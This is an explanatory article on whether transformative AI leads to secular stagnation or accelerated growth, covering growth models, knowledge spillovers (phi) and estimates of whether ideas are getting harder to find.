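# Secular Stagnation or Accelerated Growth with Transformative AI, and the Role of Knowledge Spillovers in Research

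## What are secular stagnation and accelerated growth, and what would decide between them?

Secular stagnation and accelerated growth are two possible long-run paths that economists have derived for an economy with transformative AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically important cognitive work, or that changes growth as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Under secular stagnation, the growth rate falls permanently towards zero ("secular" here means lasting rather than cyclical). Under accelerated growth, it rises to a much higher level and stays there. The models that lead to these opposite outcomes share most of their components.

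### How growth models work

A growth model starts from a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output. Output, usually GDP, is everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The inputs are capital (machines, buildings, computers), labour (people's work) and technology, the stock of knowledge about how to use the other two. Capital is special because an economy can make more of it out of its own output. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the standard saving equation:

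change in capital per year = s × Y − δ × K

Y is output, K is capital, s is the share of output that people save and invest, and δ (delta) is the share of capital that wears out each year.

An economy with capital of 300 and output of 100 saves 20 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear and tear each year. It invests 20, loses 15, and starts the next year with capital of 305. The extra capital raises output, which raises saving and adds more capital. This effect weakens over time because each extra machine adds less output when the number of workers stays the same. If 1 percent more capital raises output by a third of a percent, a common textbook value, capital rises to about 462, where wear and tear equals saving. Output stops growing at about 115, so saving raises output once, by 15 percent, but doesn't produce lasting growth.

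Technology has kept growth going. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the models in this field, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the growth of labour-augmenting technology (knowledge that lets one worker do what used to take several) at about 2 percent a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. As each worker becomes more productive, there is always use for more machines, so capital can grow in step with output. Economists call this balanced growth, in which output, capital and technology all grow at constant rates.

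How quickly extra machines lose their value depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input replaces another. A delivery firm with ten vans and ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh van. Vans and drivers are complements, so the scarcer of the two limits the number of deliveries. If the vans can drive themselves, the firm can expand by buying vans alone. The elasticity is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

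The gap between the two cases is enormous once one input becomes abundant. A standard production function with equal weights on capital and labour is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity 1/(1 − ρ).

If labour stays at 1 while capital rises from 1 to 100, the effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises from 1 to 1.98, and more capital can never take it past 2. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to about 30 and has no ceiling. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that the elasticity today is no greater than 1. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix the computer should invert, however fast it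 can do so.

Economists, following Paul Romer, call ideas non-rival because one firm's use of an idea takes nothing away from another's. A van can make only one delivery round at a time, but a better method of planning rounds can guide every van in the world at once. This produces increasing returns, because doubling the vans and drivers doubles deliveries even with the same methods, and any improvement in the methods adds more. Copying a digital program costs almost nothing, as Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, points out in *Industry 4.0?* (2023), so the amount of software at work can grow with the number of computers available to run it, whereas a skilled person's attention remains rival.

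### Two meanings of secular stagnation

Alvin Hansen introduced the phrase "secular stagnation" in the 1930s, long before the debate about AI, and used it to mean something else. He wrote of "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and of depressions that left behind a hard core of unemployment. Backhouse and Boianovsky (2016) trace his reasoning in *Secular stagnation*, a history of the idea. The American frontier had closed, population growth was slowing, and too few new inventions required heavy investment. Firms therefore invested less than households wanted to save at full employment, so total spending fell short and people were left without work. Economists used the phrase less and less after 1950.

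Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea of secular stagnation in *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer* (Summers 2013). He noted that a huge credit bubble before the 2008 financial crisis had not overheated the American economy, as inflation was subdued and unemployment unremarkable. Four years after the panic had ended, output was still falling further below what the economy could produce. He suggested that a drop in the real interest rate consistent with full employment, to minus 2 or minus 3 percent, would explain both facts. Central banks find it hard to push rates that low, so demand would stay weak for years. Summers offered this explanation tentatively ("this may all be madness").

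Support for the demand-side version has weakened recently. *The End of Secular Stagnation* (Angeloni, 2025) reports that Summers now accepts that the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, will be higher than previously expected. The Brookings research summary *What next for r* (2025) lists AI investment and government borrowing among the forces that could push the rate up.

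The other meaning concerns supply, and its best-known advocate is Robert Gordon of Northwestern University. Gordon (2015), in *Secular Stagnation*, called the conditions of 2015 the mirror image of Hansen's. In 1938 America had fast productivity growth but far too little demand, whereas in 2015 it had little slack left and productivity was barely growing. The slowdown was in potential output, the amount an economy can produce without pushing inflation up.

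Gordon's main evidence is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of productivity growth that remains after subtracting the effects of more capital and better education. It is the usual proxy for technological progress. In the United States, TFP grew by 2.17 percent a year from 1920 to 1950 and 1.79 percent from 1950 to 1972, but only 0.52 percent from 1972 to 1996. The internet boom lifted growth to 1.43 percent a year from 1996 to 2004, but it fell back to 0.54 percent from 2004 to 2014. Gordon took this as a sign that the digital revolution had run into diminishing returns. He argued that offices had web-linked computers by 2000 and flat screens by 2005, and that their methods of work hardly changed afterwards. The 2004 to 2014 figure is a poor guide to any lasting trend because the period includes the financial crisis, but the crisis cannot explain the similarly weak growth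 from 1972 to 1996.

Gordon's claim is also milder than the phrase "secular stagnation" suggests. In Gordon (2015), *Secular Stagnation on the Supply Side*, he defines it as a slowing of potential growth to half or less of its historical pace. The semi-endogenous growth models that Charles Jones of Stanford pioneered in the 1990s can imply even slower growth. In these models, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady growth requires an ever larger research effort. Davidson notes that the number of researchers grew exponentially over the previous 80 years, while income per person grew at only a constant rate. If slower population growth also slows growth in the number of researchers, these models predict that income growth will slow too.

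The two meanings partly overlap. Hansen blamed slow population growth and a lack of inventions, which are supply-side causes, and Gordon noted that an economy with slow potential growth needs less new capital, which weakens demand. The meanings still differ in that more spending can cure a shortage of demand but not a shortage of new ideas. Below, secular stagnation means the supply-side kind in its strict form, a lasting decline of the growth rate towards zero.

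### Four paths on one scale

Small differences in growth rates become very large ones over a working lifetime.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after 30 years | Where the rate belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 years | 1.3 times as large | a stage on the way down in secular stagnation |
| 2.5 percent | 28 years | 2.1 times | balanced growth near today's rate |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 17 times | accelerated growth |
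| 25 percent | 3.1 years | about 800 times | accelerated growth, if the rate stays there |

The fourth path, explosive growth, has no single row, because its growth rate keeps rising. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before. If the first took 28 years and every later one half as long as its predecessor, infinitely many doublings would fit into 56 years. Economists call that mathematical limit a singularity. (Davidson uses "explosive growth" more loosely, for any growth of world output above 30 percent a year.)

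Under secular stagnation, living standards can keep rising even as the growth rate falls towards zero. For example, if an economy's output rises by the same amount every year, it grows without limit, but its growth rate falls from 1 percent when output is 100 times the yearly increase to 0.5 percent when it is 200 times.

The richest economies are close to the second row. US income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which discusses Jones's work, suggests that all these inventions may have been necessary just to keep the rate at 2 percent. If so, steady growth has required increasing effort, and one more general-purpose technology might only sustain that rate.

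Total output grows faster than income per person when the population is rising. US output growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). The official release, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), puts growth in the latest quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the quarter before. Quarterly growth varies too much for this to show a new trend. In Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), it rises from 0.1 percent at the start of 2025 to 4 percent three months later, then falls to 0.2 percent by the end of that year. Econbrowser, writing when the estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was still 3.4 percent, attributed the improvement mainly to firms adding unsold goods to their inventories. Spending on AI was very strong, but much of it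 went on imports, which add nothing to domestic output.

Worldwide, the half-century to 2016 looks more like a slowdown. *The Post-Growth Challenge* (Jackson 2018) estimates that trend growth of world output fell from 5.5 percent in 1966 to little more than 2.5 percent in 2016. Over a much longer period, growth has accelerated. In the data that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The figures for early centuries are rough, but constant growth is plainly a recent pattern that need not continue.

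Each path has had its supporters. Gordon expected a long period of slow growth, though not a fall to zero. Balanced growth was the usual professional forecast before the current wave of AI. In a survey that Davidson cites, economists' mean estimate for growth in world income per person up to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, but the survey did not prompt them to consider advanced AI. Growiec and his co-authors, in the Brookings working paper *Hardware and software*, expect AI to automate production fully and raise the growth rate by an order of magnitude, roughly the step from the second row to the fourth. Trammell and Korinek think a regime of rapid growth is likely at some point, and show that growth would keep accelerating if the machines kept improving and no fixed resource, such as land, held it back. Jones calls an acceleration distinctly possible but expects a long delay, since most of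 the tasks that limit output must be automated first. Davidson found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

### The two deciding assumptions

Much of this disagreement depends on two questions. The first is whether machines can do every essential task. A task is essential if output is impossible without it. If machines can do them all, automation is full, and the economy can expand by building more machines, like the firm with self-driving vans. If even one essential cognitive task can be done only by people, automation is partial, and human thinking stays scarce no matter how many computers are added.

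The other question is how existing knowledge affects the search for new knowledge. Growth economists call this effect a knowledge spillover and measure its strength with an exponent, φ (phi). In Growiec's version, φ = 1 means doubling the stock of knowledge doubles the effective brainpower of a given research staff. If φ is between 0 and 1, the gain is smaller. If φ is below 0, past discoveries make the same staff less effective, because the easier discoveries have already been made.

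Growiec works out what each combination implies in the long run for a world whose population has stopped growing:

| Can machines do every essential task? | Knowledge spillovers | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | any strength | accelerated growth |
| No | proportional or stronger (φ of 1 or more) | balanced growth, not clearly faster or slower than before |
| No | weaker than proportional (φ below 1) | secular stagnation |

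The question of automation comes first because, under full automation, growth comes from accumulating machines and weak spillovers cannot stop it. Spillovers decide the outcome only if human thinking remains scarce, since better knowledge is then the only way to get more from a fixed number of minds. In the bottom row, output keeps rising slowly if knowledge lasts forever and levels off if old knowledge decays. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later study built on the same framework, likewise finds that a tenfold acceleration is possible only with full automation.

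The outcome in the top row is not guaranteed. The new growth rate depends on how much people save and how productive the machines are, and Trammell and Korinek note that growth would not take off if saving were negligible or if machines took very long to build their own replacements. The table also contains no case of explosive growth. In Growiec's model, better knowledge improves the instructions that machines follow, but the physical work a machine can do stays fixed, so growth settles at a constant rate.

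## How do knowledge spillovers determine whether research can sustain growth?

As long as people have to do some of the essential thinking, lasting growth must come from new knowledge that makes each mind more productive. Growth economists describe the supply of new knowledge with a short equation:

new knowledge per year = R × A^φ

A is the stock of existing knowledge. R is research effort, the number of researchers times a constant for how productive they are. The exponent φ measures the knowledge spillover. When knowledge doubles, the amount each researcher discovers in a year is multiplied by 2^φ, which is 2 if φ is 1, about 1.4 if φ is 0.5, 1 if φ is 0, and a half if φ is −1.

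### Standing on shoulders and fishing out

A spillover is a benefit that its creator cannot charge for. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the example of an inventor who patents a widget. Nobody else may make widgets without permission, but anyone may study the patent and learn something that helps them design a "wodget". Each invention therefore adds to a pool of knowledge that every researcher can use at the same time.

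This pool can make researchers more productive. In Romer's example, an engineer working today gets more done than one with the same amount of education 100 years earlier, because other people solved so many design problems in between. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls this the "standing on shoulders" effect. The opposite effect is "fishing out", which he compares to a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next fish harder to find.

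Both effects can operate at once. Chemists have far better instruments than they had a century ago but fewer simple compounds left to discover. φ measures only the net effect, so a value of 0 could mean that past knowledge has no influence on research or that two strong influences cancel out.

A third effect is duplication. Twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many ideas, because some of them will make the same discovery. Jones represents this with a separate exponent, λ, on the number of current researchers, while φ describes how earlier discoveries affect research today.

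### Romer's model and Jones's objection

Dividing the research equation by A turns it into a growth rate:

growth rate of knowledge = R / A^(1−φ)

Romer set φ at 1. The denominator is then always 1, so the growth rate equals R, and a research staff of constant size can keep knowledge growing at a constant rate forever. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose φ = 1 partly because it made the algebra easier and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. Whether they would diminish later was, in his view, an empirical question that this kind of theory could not answer.

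In his model, the productivity of skilled people in manufacturing rises in proportion to knowledge. He noted that if their productivity in research rose by less, they would gradually move from research to manufacturing, which would also slow growth.

If the growth rate equals R, as the assumption implies, doubling the number of researchers should permanently double the growth rate. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research grew more than fivefold in the decades after the early 1950s. By Romer's equation, a fivefold increase should have raised growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, yet productivity growth did not rise.

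*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) made this mismatch the central objection to Romer's model and others like it. A companion paper, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995), generalized the argument. American growth rates have shown no large, lasting changes, so whatever determines them must have been just as steady, or its movements must have cancelled out.

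Under the second possibility, Romer's assumption that φ is 1 could still hold. As an economy grows, it may spread its researchers over more products, so that the number working on each one stays the same. Growth would then hold steady. Jones preferred to assume that φ is below 1. In that case, A^(1−φ) rises as knowledge accumulates, and research effort has to rise with it to keep the growth rate constant. It is then unsurprising that a fivefold increase in researchers brought no gain in growth.

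### Growth with a constant research effort

The clearest way to see what φ does is to hold research effort constant. Let the stock of knowledge be 1 today and let it be growing at 2 percent a year, so that R is 0.02. The research equation then implies that A^(1−φ) rises by the same amount every year:

A^(1−φ) = 1 + (1 − φ) × 0.02 × t

where t is the number of years from now. (At φ = 1 both sides are simply 1, and knowledge grows exponentially.) Since the growth rate is R divided by A^(1−φ), it follows that

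growth rate after t years = 0.02 / (1 + (1 − φ) × 0.02 × t)

| φ | Growth rate after 100 years | Knowledge after 100 years (today = 1) | Yearly change in research effort that would keep growth at 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | infinite | infinite | −1 percent |
| 1 | 2 percent | 7.4 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 percent | 4 | +1 percent |
| 0 | 0.67 percent | 3 | +2 percent |
| −2.1 | 0.28 percent | 1.9 | +6.2 percent |

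The value in the bottom row is close to published estimates for the American economy as a whole.

For every φ below 1, growth slows quickly at first and then more gradually. At φ = 0, the growth rate takes 50 years to fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, and another 100 years to fall to 0.5 percent. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before. At φ = −2.1, the first halving takes only 16 years.

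When φ is above 1, growth accelerates instead. At φ = 1.5, the growth rate doubles to 4 percent in 50 years and doubles again in the next 25, and knowledge becomes infinite in year 100. No real quantity can become infinite, so something else must limit growth before then. In Growiec's model, the limit comes from research capital, the machines and laboratories that researchers need.

Groth, Koch and Steger would not count the slowing paths as stagnation. In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, they argue that growth theory needs a broader idea of regular growth than the exponential kind. They propose paths on which the growth rate falls by a percentage proportional to the growth rate itself. The formula above describes such a path, with 1 − φ as the constant of proportionality. At φ = 0, for example, a growth rate of 2 percent shrinks by 2 percent of its value in a year, to about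 1.96 percent, while a growth rate of 1 percent shrinks by only 1 percent of its value. They show that such paths fill the whole range between exponential growth and complete stagnation.

The differences within that range are large. After 1,000 years of constant research effort, knowledge would be 121 times today's level at φ = 0.5, but less than 4 times at φ = −2.1. Both cases meet the strict definition of secular stagnation, because the growth rate would be below 0.2 percent. Knowledge never reaches a ceiling in either case.

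The stock of knowledge has a ceiling if old knowledge also decays. If half a percent of knowledge becomes useless each year and research initially adds 2.5 percent, net growth again begins at 2 percent, but knowledge levels off at 25 times today's stock if φ is 0.5, at 5 times if φ is 0 and at 1.7 times if φ is −2.1. *Industry 4.0* gives three reasons why knowledge might decay: societies can lose it, as happened after the fall of Rome; new findings can make it obsolete; and people may find it harder to locate what they need as knowledge accumulates. Growiec nevertheless thinks the rate of decay is now very small, and perhaps has been close to zero since printed books became common.

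When knowledge decays and fishing out is very strong, an economy can alternate between high and low innovation. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) model such an economy in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*. When knowledge runs ahead of its long-run path, new discoveries become so hard that they no longer replace what goes out of date, and the stock of knowledge shrinks. Discoveries then become easier again, knowledge overshoots in the other direction, and the cycle repeats. The paper describes the parameter values behind its most complex cycles as a theoretical stress test, so the result is a mathematical possibility, not a forecast.

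### Why the threshold is 1 and not 0

With a constant number of researchers, growth holds steady only if φ = 1, meaning that each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the stock of knowledge. If φ is between 0 and 1, past knowledge helps researchers, but growth still slows. With φ = 0.5, for example, the stock of knowledge has quadrupled after 100 years, and each researcher discovers twice as much in a year as today. Because growth is a percentage of the existing stock, adding twice as many discoveries to a stock four times as large gives half the growth rate.

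A second reason to treat 1 as the important value of φ is that this threshold doesn't depend on how knowledge is measured. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually measure knowledge by its effect on productivity, and other values of φ depend on the measure. Suppose φ is 0.5 when A counts designs, and doubling productivity takes 16 times as many designs. By the time productivity has doubled, each researcher produces four times as many new designs a year. Designs therefore grow a quarter as fast in percentage terms, and so does productivity. Since productivity is twice as high, its yearly gain is half what it was, which corresponds to a φ of −1. The same economy shows standing on shoulders when knowledge is measured in designs and fishing out when it is measured by productivity. But a φ of exactly 1 is 1 in both measures, and a φ below 1 stays below 1, so the choice of measure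 doesn't change whether growth fades.

Economists who study AI research use the same dividing line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies Jones's equation to the efficiency of AI algorithms, holding the number of human researchers fixed. Progress fizzles out if a 1 percent improvement in the algorithms speeds up further improvement by less than 1 percent, and it accelerates if the effect is larger. The paper calls an effect of exactly 1 percent a "knife-edge" and notes that the measured effect is well below that in industries from farming to semiconductors. The calculation changes once AI systems do part of the research, because better algorithms then also add to research effort.

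The knife-edge at φ = 1 matters less over a century than in the limit. With φ at 0.95, growth that starts at 2 percent is still 1.8 percent after 100 years and takes 1,000 years to fall to 1 percent. With φ at 1.05, the singularity is also 1,000 years away. For practical purposes, both are close to Romer's steady growth. Growth over the next few generations depends much more on whether φ is near 1 or far below it than on which side of 1 it falls.

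All these calculations also assume that φ never changes. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and point out that growth can then come in spurts, because an effect above 1 today may not stay above 1 after the next round of progress. Romer thought the very distant future had little bearing on his own question of how policy and other conditions affect the growth rate. But it matters a great deal for long-run scenarios, because the prediction that growth fades to zero applies an exponent estimated from past decades to stocks of knowledge that do not yet exist.

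### One exponent under several names

Economists label the same values of φ differently. Jones takes 0 as the neutral point, so he counts the spillover as positive when φ is 0.5, because past knowledge helps researchers. Growiec takes 1 as the neutral point in *Industry 4.0*, because at that value knowledge enters research the same way it enters ordinary production. He calls every φ below 1 a negative spillover, even though past knowledge still makes researchers more productive when φ is between 0 and 1. When he concludes that negative spillovers lead to a slowdown, he includes cases that Jones would call positive.

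Growiec has also changed how he uses the exponent φ. In his earlier paper, *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?*, knowledge already raises the productivity of researchers' thinking, and A^φ then multiplies the whole output of research. Setting φ = 0 there adds no further spillover and is equivalent to φ = 1 in *Industry 4.0*. He moved the exponent because multiplying the whole output of research implies that knowledge also improves the physical side of research, such as the energy efficiency of machines, without limit. The laws of thermodynamics rule that out, so in *Industry 4.0* the spillover affects only software, his term for human thinking and computer programs together.

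Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who measured how quickly ideas become harder to find, use β = 1 − φ instead of φ. A higher β means that ideas become harder to find more quickly.

| φ in Jones and in *Industry 4.0* | φ in *What will drive global economic growth* | β in Bloom and co-authors | Jones's description | Growiec's description in *Industry 4.0* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | positive | positive |
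| 1 | 0 | 0 | positive | no spillover |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | positive | weakly negative |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | neutral | negative |
| −2.1 | −3.1 | 3.1 | negative (fishing out) | strongly negative (fishing out) |

The conversion between Growiec's papers and Jones's equation applies when human thinking is the scarce input in research. Below, φ has the meaning given in the first column.

### Population growth as the source of new researchers

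Research effort has not been constant in the past, partly because the world has had more and more people to do research. Suppose that the number of researchers grows at the same rate as the population, n. The growth rate of knowledge is R / A^(1−φ), and it can stay constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at the rate n. The bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of knowledge. Setting the two equal gives the central result of the semi-endogenous models, which holds for any φ below 1:

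long-run growth rate of knowledge = n / (1 − φ)

If the population grows by 1 percent a year, knowledge grows by 2 percent a year when φ is 0.5, by 1 percent when φ is 0, and by 0.32 percent when φ is −2.1. Accounting for duplicated research multiplies each figure by λ. The formula does not apply when φ is 1, because a growing number of researchers would then make the growth rate rise without end.

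The formula does not include the share of people who work in research or any policy. Moving more people into research still raises the level of knowledge, but it speeds up growth only temporarily. If φ is 0.5, doubling the share of researchers eventually makes the stock of knowledge 4 times as large as it would otherwise have been. The stock becomes twice as large if φ is 0, and only a quarter larger if φ is −2.1.

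*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones, 2002) concludes from rising education and research intensity that the American economy is far from its long-run path, despite its steady growth. The share of workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. That share cannot rise forever, and once it stops rising, only population growth can add researchers. For example, if φ were 0 and the number of researchers grew by 2 percent a year, half of that from a rising share, growth would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent when the share stopped rising.

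Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus both derived versions of the link between population and growth in the 1960s, as Jones recounts. Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result". Phelps also found it odd but came to believe it, and in 1968 he wrote that he would not halve the populations of the past "for fear of losing Mozart in the process". The link arises because ideas are non-rival and a larger population contains more people who might have them. The relevant population is that of all the countries that produce ideas, since Taiwan, for instance, uses discoveries from the whole world.

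World population may stop growing. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reports that women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average in the latest United Nations figures, with 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman. Forecasters usually expected world population to level off at eight to ten billion, but Jones examines what happens if it shrinks instead.

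If the population keeps shrinking, growth ends for every φ up to and including 1. When the population falls by 1 percent a year, all future research effort adds up to only 100 times this year's effort, so knowledge can never advance further than a research staff of today's size would take it in 100 years. For growth that starts at 2 percent, the table of constant-effort paths gives the ceilings: 7.4 times today's knowledge at φ = 1, 4 times at 0.5, 3 times at 0 and 1.9 times at −2.1. Jones starts from growth of 1 percent and finds that income per person ends up 2.7 times as high as today in Romer's case (φ = 1), but only 60 to 90 percent higher with φ between −1 and −2. He calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", because living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero.

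Even a small population keeps producing ideas if its size stays constant, so its living standards have no ceiling, unlike those of a shrinking population. A slower decline also leads to higher final income. If the population shrank by half a percent a year instead of 1 percent, Jones's formula would put final income at 7.4 times today's level in Romer's case. Changes such as a rising share of people in research or a recovery in birth rates could delay stagnation. Research done by machines would remove its cause, because research effort would no longer depend on the number of people.

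Jones also examines whether policy could prevent the decline. In a version of the model where parents choose how many children to have, they have too few from society's point of view because they don't account for the ideas those children would contribute to everyone else. If the government corrects this early enough, population and income can grow again. If it waits too long, even the best available policy leaves the economy on the path to the Empty Planet.

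## Are spillovers strong enough in practice, or are ideas getting harder to find?

Most estimates put φ below 1, and well below 0 for the American economy as a whole. Economists disagree less about these numbers than about their cause. The estimates compare productivity growth with the amount of research, and the growing stock of knowledge is only one of several possible reasons why productivity growth has not risen in proportion to research.

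### Measuring research productivity

The standard reference is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Their method rests on a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of knowledge / number of researchers

Research productivity stays constant if φ is 1. If φ is lower, research productivity falls by β percent whenever knowledge grows by 1 percent, where β is 1 − φ. Dividing the yearly percentage fall in research productivity by the yearly percentage growth of knowledge therefore gives β.

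In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of college graduates, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. A headcount of researchers would leave out laboratories and count a brilliant chemist the same as a mediocre one. Dividing by wages rather than consumer prices matters because if wages and a laboratory's budget both double, the laboratory employs the same people as before. Counting that as twice the research would make research productivity appear to fall when it had not.

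Computer chips are their clearest case. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or steady growth of 35 percent a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. If φ were 1, growth would have risen 18-fold too. It stayed steady, so research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of 0.2, so φ is 0.8. The factor of 18 drops to 8 if each firm's research budget counts only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 under a broader definition of research spending, but φ stays between about 0.8 and 0.9.

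For crops, the measure of knowledge is yield per acre. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady pace, while spending on better seeds grew much faster. The estimated decline in research productivity is steeper when research includes only work on seeds than when it also includes crop protection. Under the broader definition, research productivity in cotton rose.

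| Field | Measure of knowledge | Yearly change in research productivity | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | transistors per chip | −6.8 percent | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corn | yield per acre | −9.9 to −6.2 percent | 7.2 to 4.5 | −6.2 to −3.5 |
| Soybeans | yield per acre | −7.3 to −4.4 percent | 6.3 to 3.8 | −5.3 to −2.8 |
| Wheat | yield per acre | −6.1 to −3.3 percent | 6.8 to 3.7 | −5.8 to −2.7 |
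| Cotton | yield per acre | −3.4 to +1.3 percent | 2.5 to −0.9 | −1.5 to 1.9 |
| Listed firms | sales, staff, market value or sales per worker | −14.5 to −4.5 percent | 1.8 to 0.9 | −0.8 to 0.1 |

Chips have one of the fastest declines in research productivity in the table, but also the highest φ outside cotton. Demand for better chips was so strong that firms kept adding researchers, and knowledge advanced so far each year that even mild diminishing returns made research productivity fall steeply.

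Research productivity has also fallen in medicine, though less regularly. These data don't yield a value of φ, because medical results are not measured as a growth rate. Research effort in the American drug industry rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. New drug approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving them down by a factor of 5 over the whole period. For cancer, the decline depends heavily on how research is measured. Gains in survival per scientific publication fell by only 0.6 percent a year, but gains per clinical trial fell by 5.7 percent a year. Some cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before its productivity fell, which a single constant φ cannot describe.

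The firms in the bottom row are publicly listed American companies. Among the 469 that Bloom and colleagues could follow across three decades, research productivity rose at about 12 percent, stayed roughly constant at about 4 percent, and fell at the rest. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) found diminishing returns in three decades of firm data from China and Germany, so the decline isn't limited to the United States.

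### The economy-wide figure and its unit

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure knowledge by total factor productivity (TFP). American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while TFP growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1 percent a year. TFP grew by roughly 1.5 to 1.6 percent a year, which implies a β between 3.1 and 3.4, depending on the exact averages. The value usually quoted is 3.1, which corresponds to a φ of −2.1.

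Other reasonable choices change the estimate of β considerably. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so the pay of a graduate of constant ability may have risen faster than the statistics suggest. To allow for this, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in their *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, add 1 percentage point to yearly wage growth and get a β of 2.5. Using GDP per person instead of wages gives 2.6. Duplicated research would lower the estimate further. If duplication halved the effective growth of research effort, which Bloom and colleagues regard as an extreme adjustment, β would still be about 1.8 and φ about −0.8.

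The estimates of β and φ also depend on how knowledge is measured. Growth models usually treat knowledge as labour-augmenting. With the textbook weight of one third on capital, a 1 percent rise in TFP corresponds to a 1.5 percent rise in labour-augmenting knowledge. The same data then give a β of about 2.1 and a φ of about −1.1. Applying the TFP-based φ of −2.1 to labour-augmenting knowledge that grows by 2 percent a year exaggerates the slowdown, because it implies that growth would halve in 16 years with constant research effort, when it would take about 24.

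None of these adjustments lifts φ near 1. To get there, one has to argue that something other than past discoveries caused the fall.

### Research capital and talent

A shortage of research equipment may be one reason ideas are getting harder to find. Jakub Growiec, Peter McAdam and Jakub Mućk include both researchers and research capital as inputs in their research equation. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) summarize the argument of this and related work: the two inputs are complements, and declines in research capital have made ideas harder to find.

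Counting equipment as well as researchers changes the measured decline in research productivity. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and growth stays the same while the number of researchers quadruples. Productivity per researcher has then fallen by a factor of 4. But if equipment has only doubled, the combined research input has risen by a factor of 2.7, so productivity has really fallen by a factor of 2.7. The rest of the measured decline comes from each researcher having less equipment. If equipment had instead grown eightfold, the combined input would have risen by a factor of 5.3, and finding ideas would have become even harder than the headcount suggests. The direction of the correction depends on whether equipment per researcher fell or rose.

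Bloom and colleagues include spending on equipment in their measure, but they convert it into a number of graduates. This assumes that a laboratory short of microscopes could compensate by hiring more staff. If equipment and staff are complements, the conversion is wrong.

Research capital also changes how φ relates to long-run growth, because a richer economy can buy more of it. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, give research capital its own exponent, here called κ (kappa), and derive

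long-run growth rate of knowledge = n × (λ + κ) / (1 − φ − κ)

where n is population growth and λ is the exponent on researchers. They illustrate it with φ at 0.5 and λ at 0.4. Knowledge then grows at the same rate as the population if κ is 0.05, and twice as fast if κ is 0.2. At κ = 0.5 the denominator reaches zero, and growth no longer needs a growing population at all. With φ at −1.1, the rise in κ from 0.05 to 0.2 does much less. It lifts the growth of knowledge from 0.22 to 0.32 times population growth.

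American research has used little capital so far. In academic science and engineering, equipment and software account for between 3 and 20 percent of spending, depending on the field. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the research equation for deep learning from 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and found that a firm doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive. They calculated that if all American research came to resemble it, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years. That result depends on a φ of about 0.5. They took this value from a survey of earlier estimates, and it is far above the figure of Bloom and colleagues.

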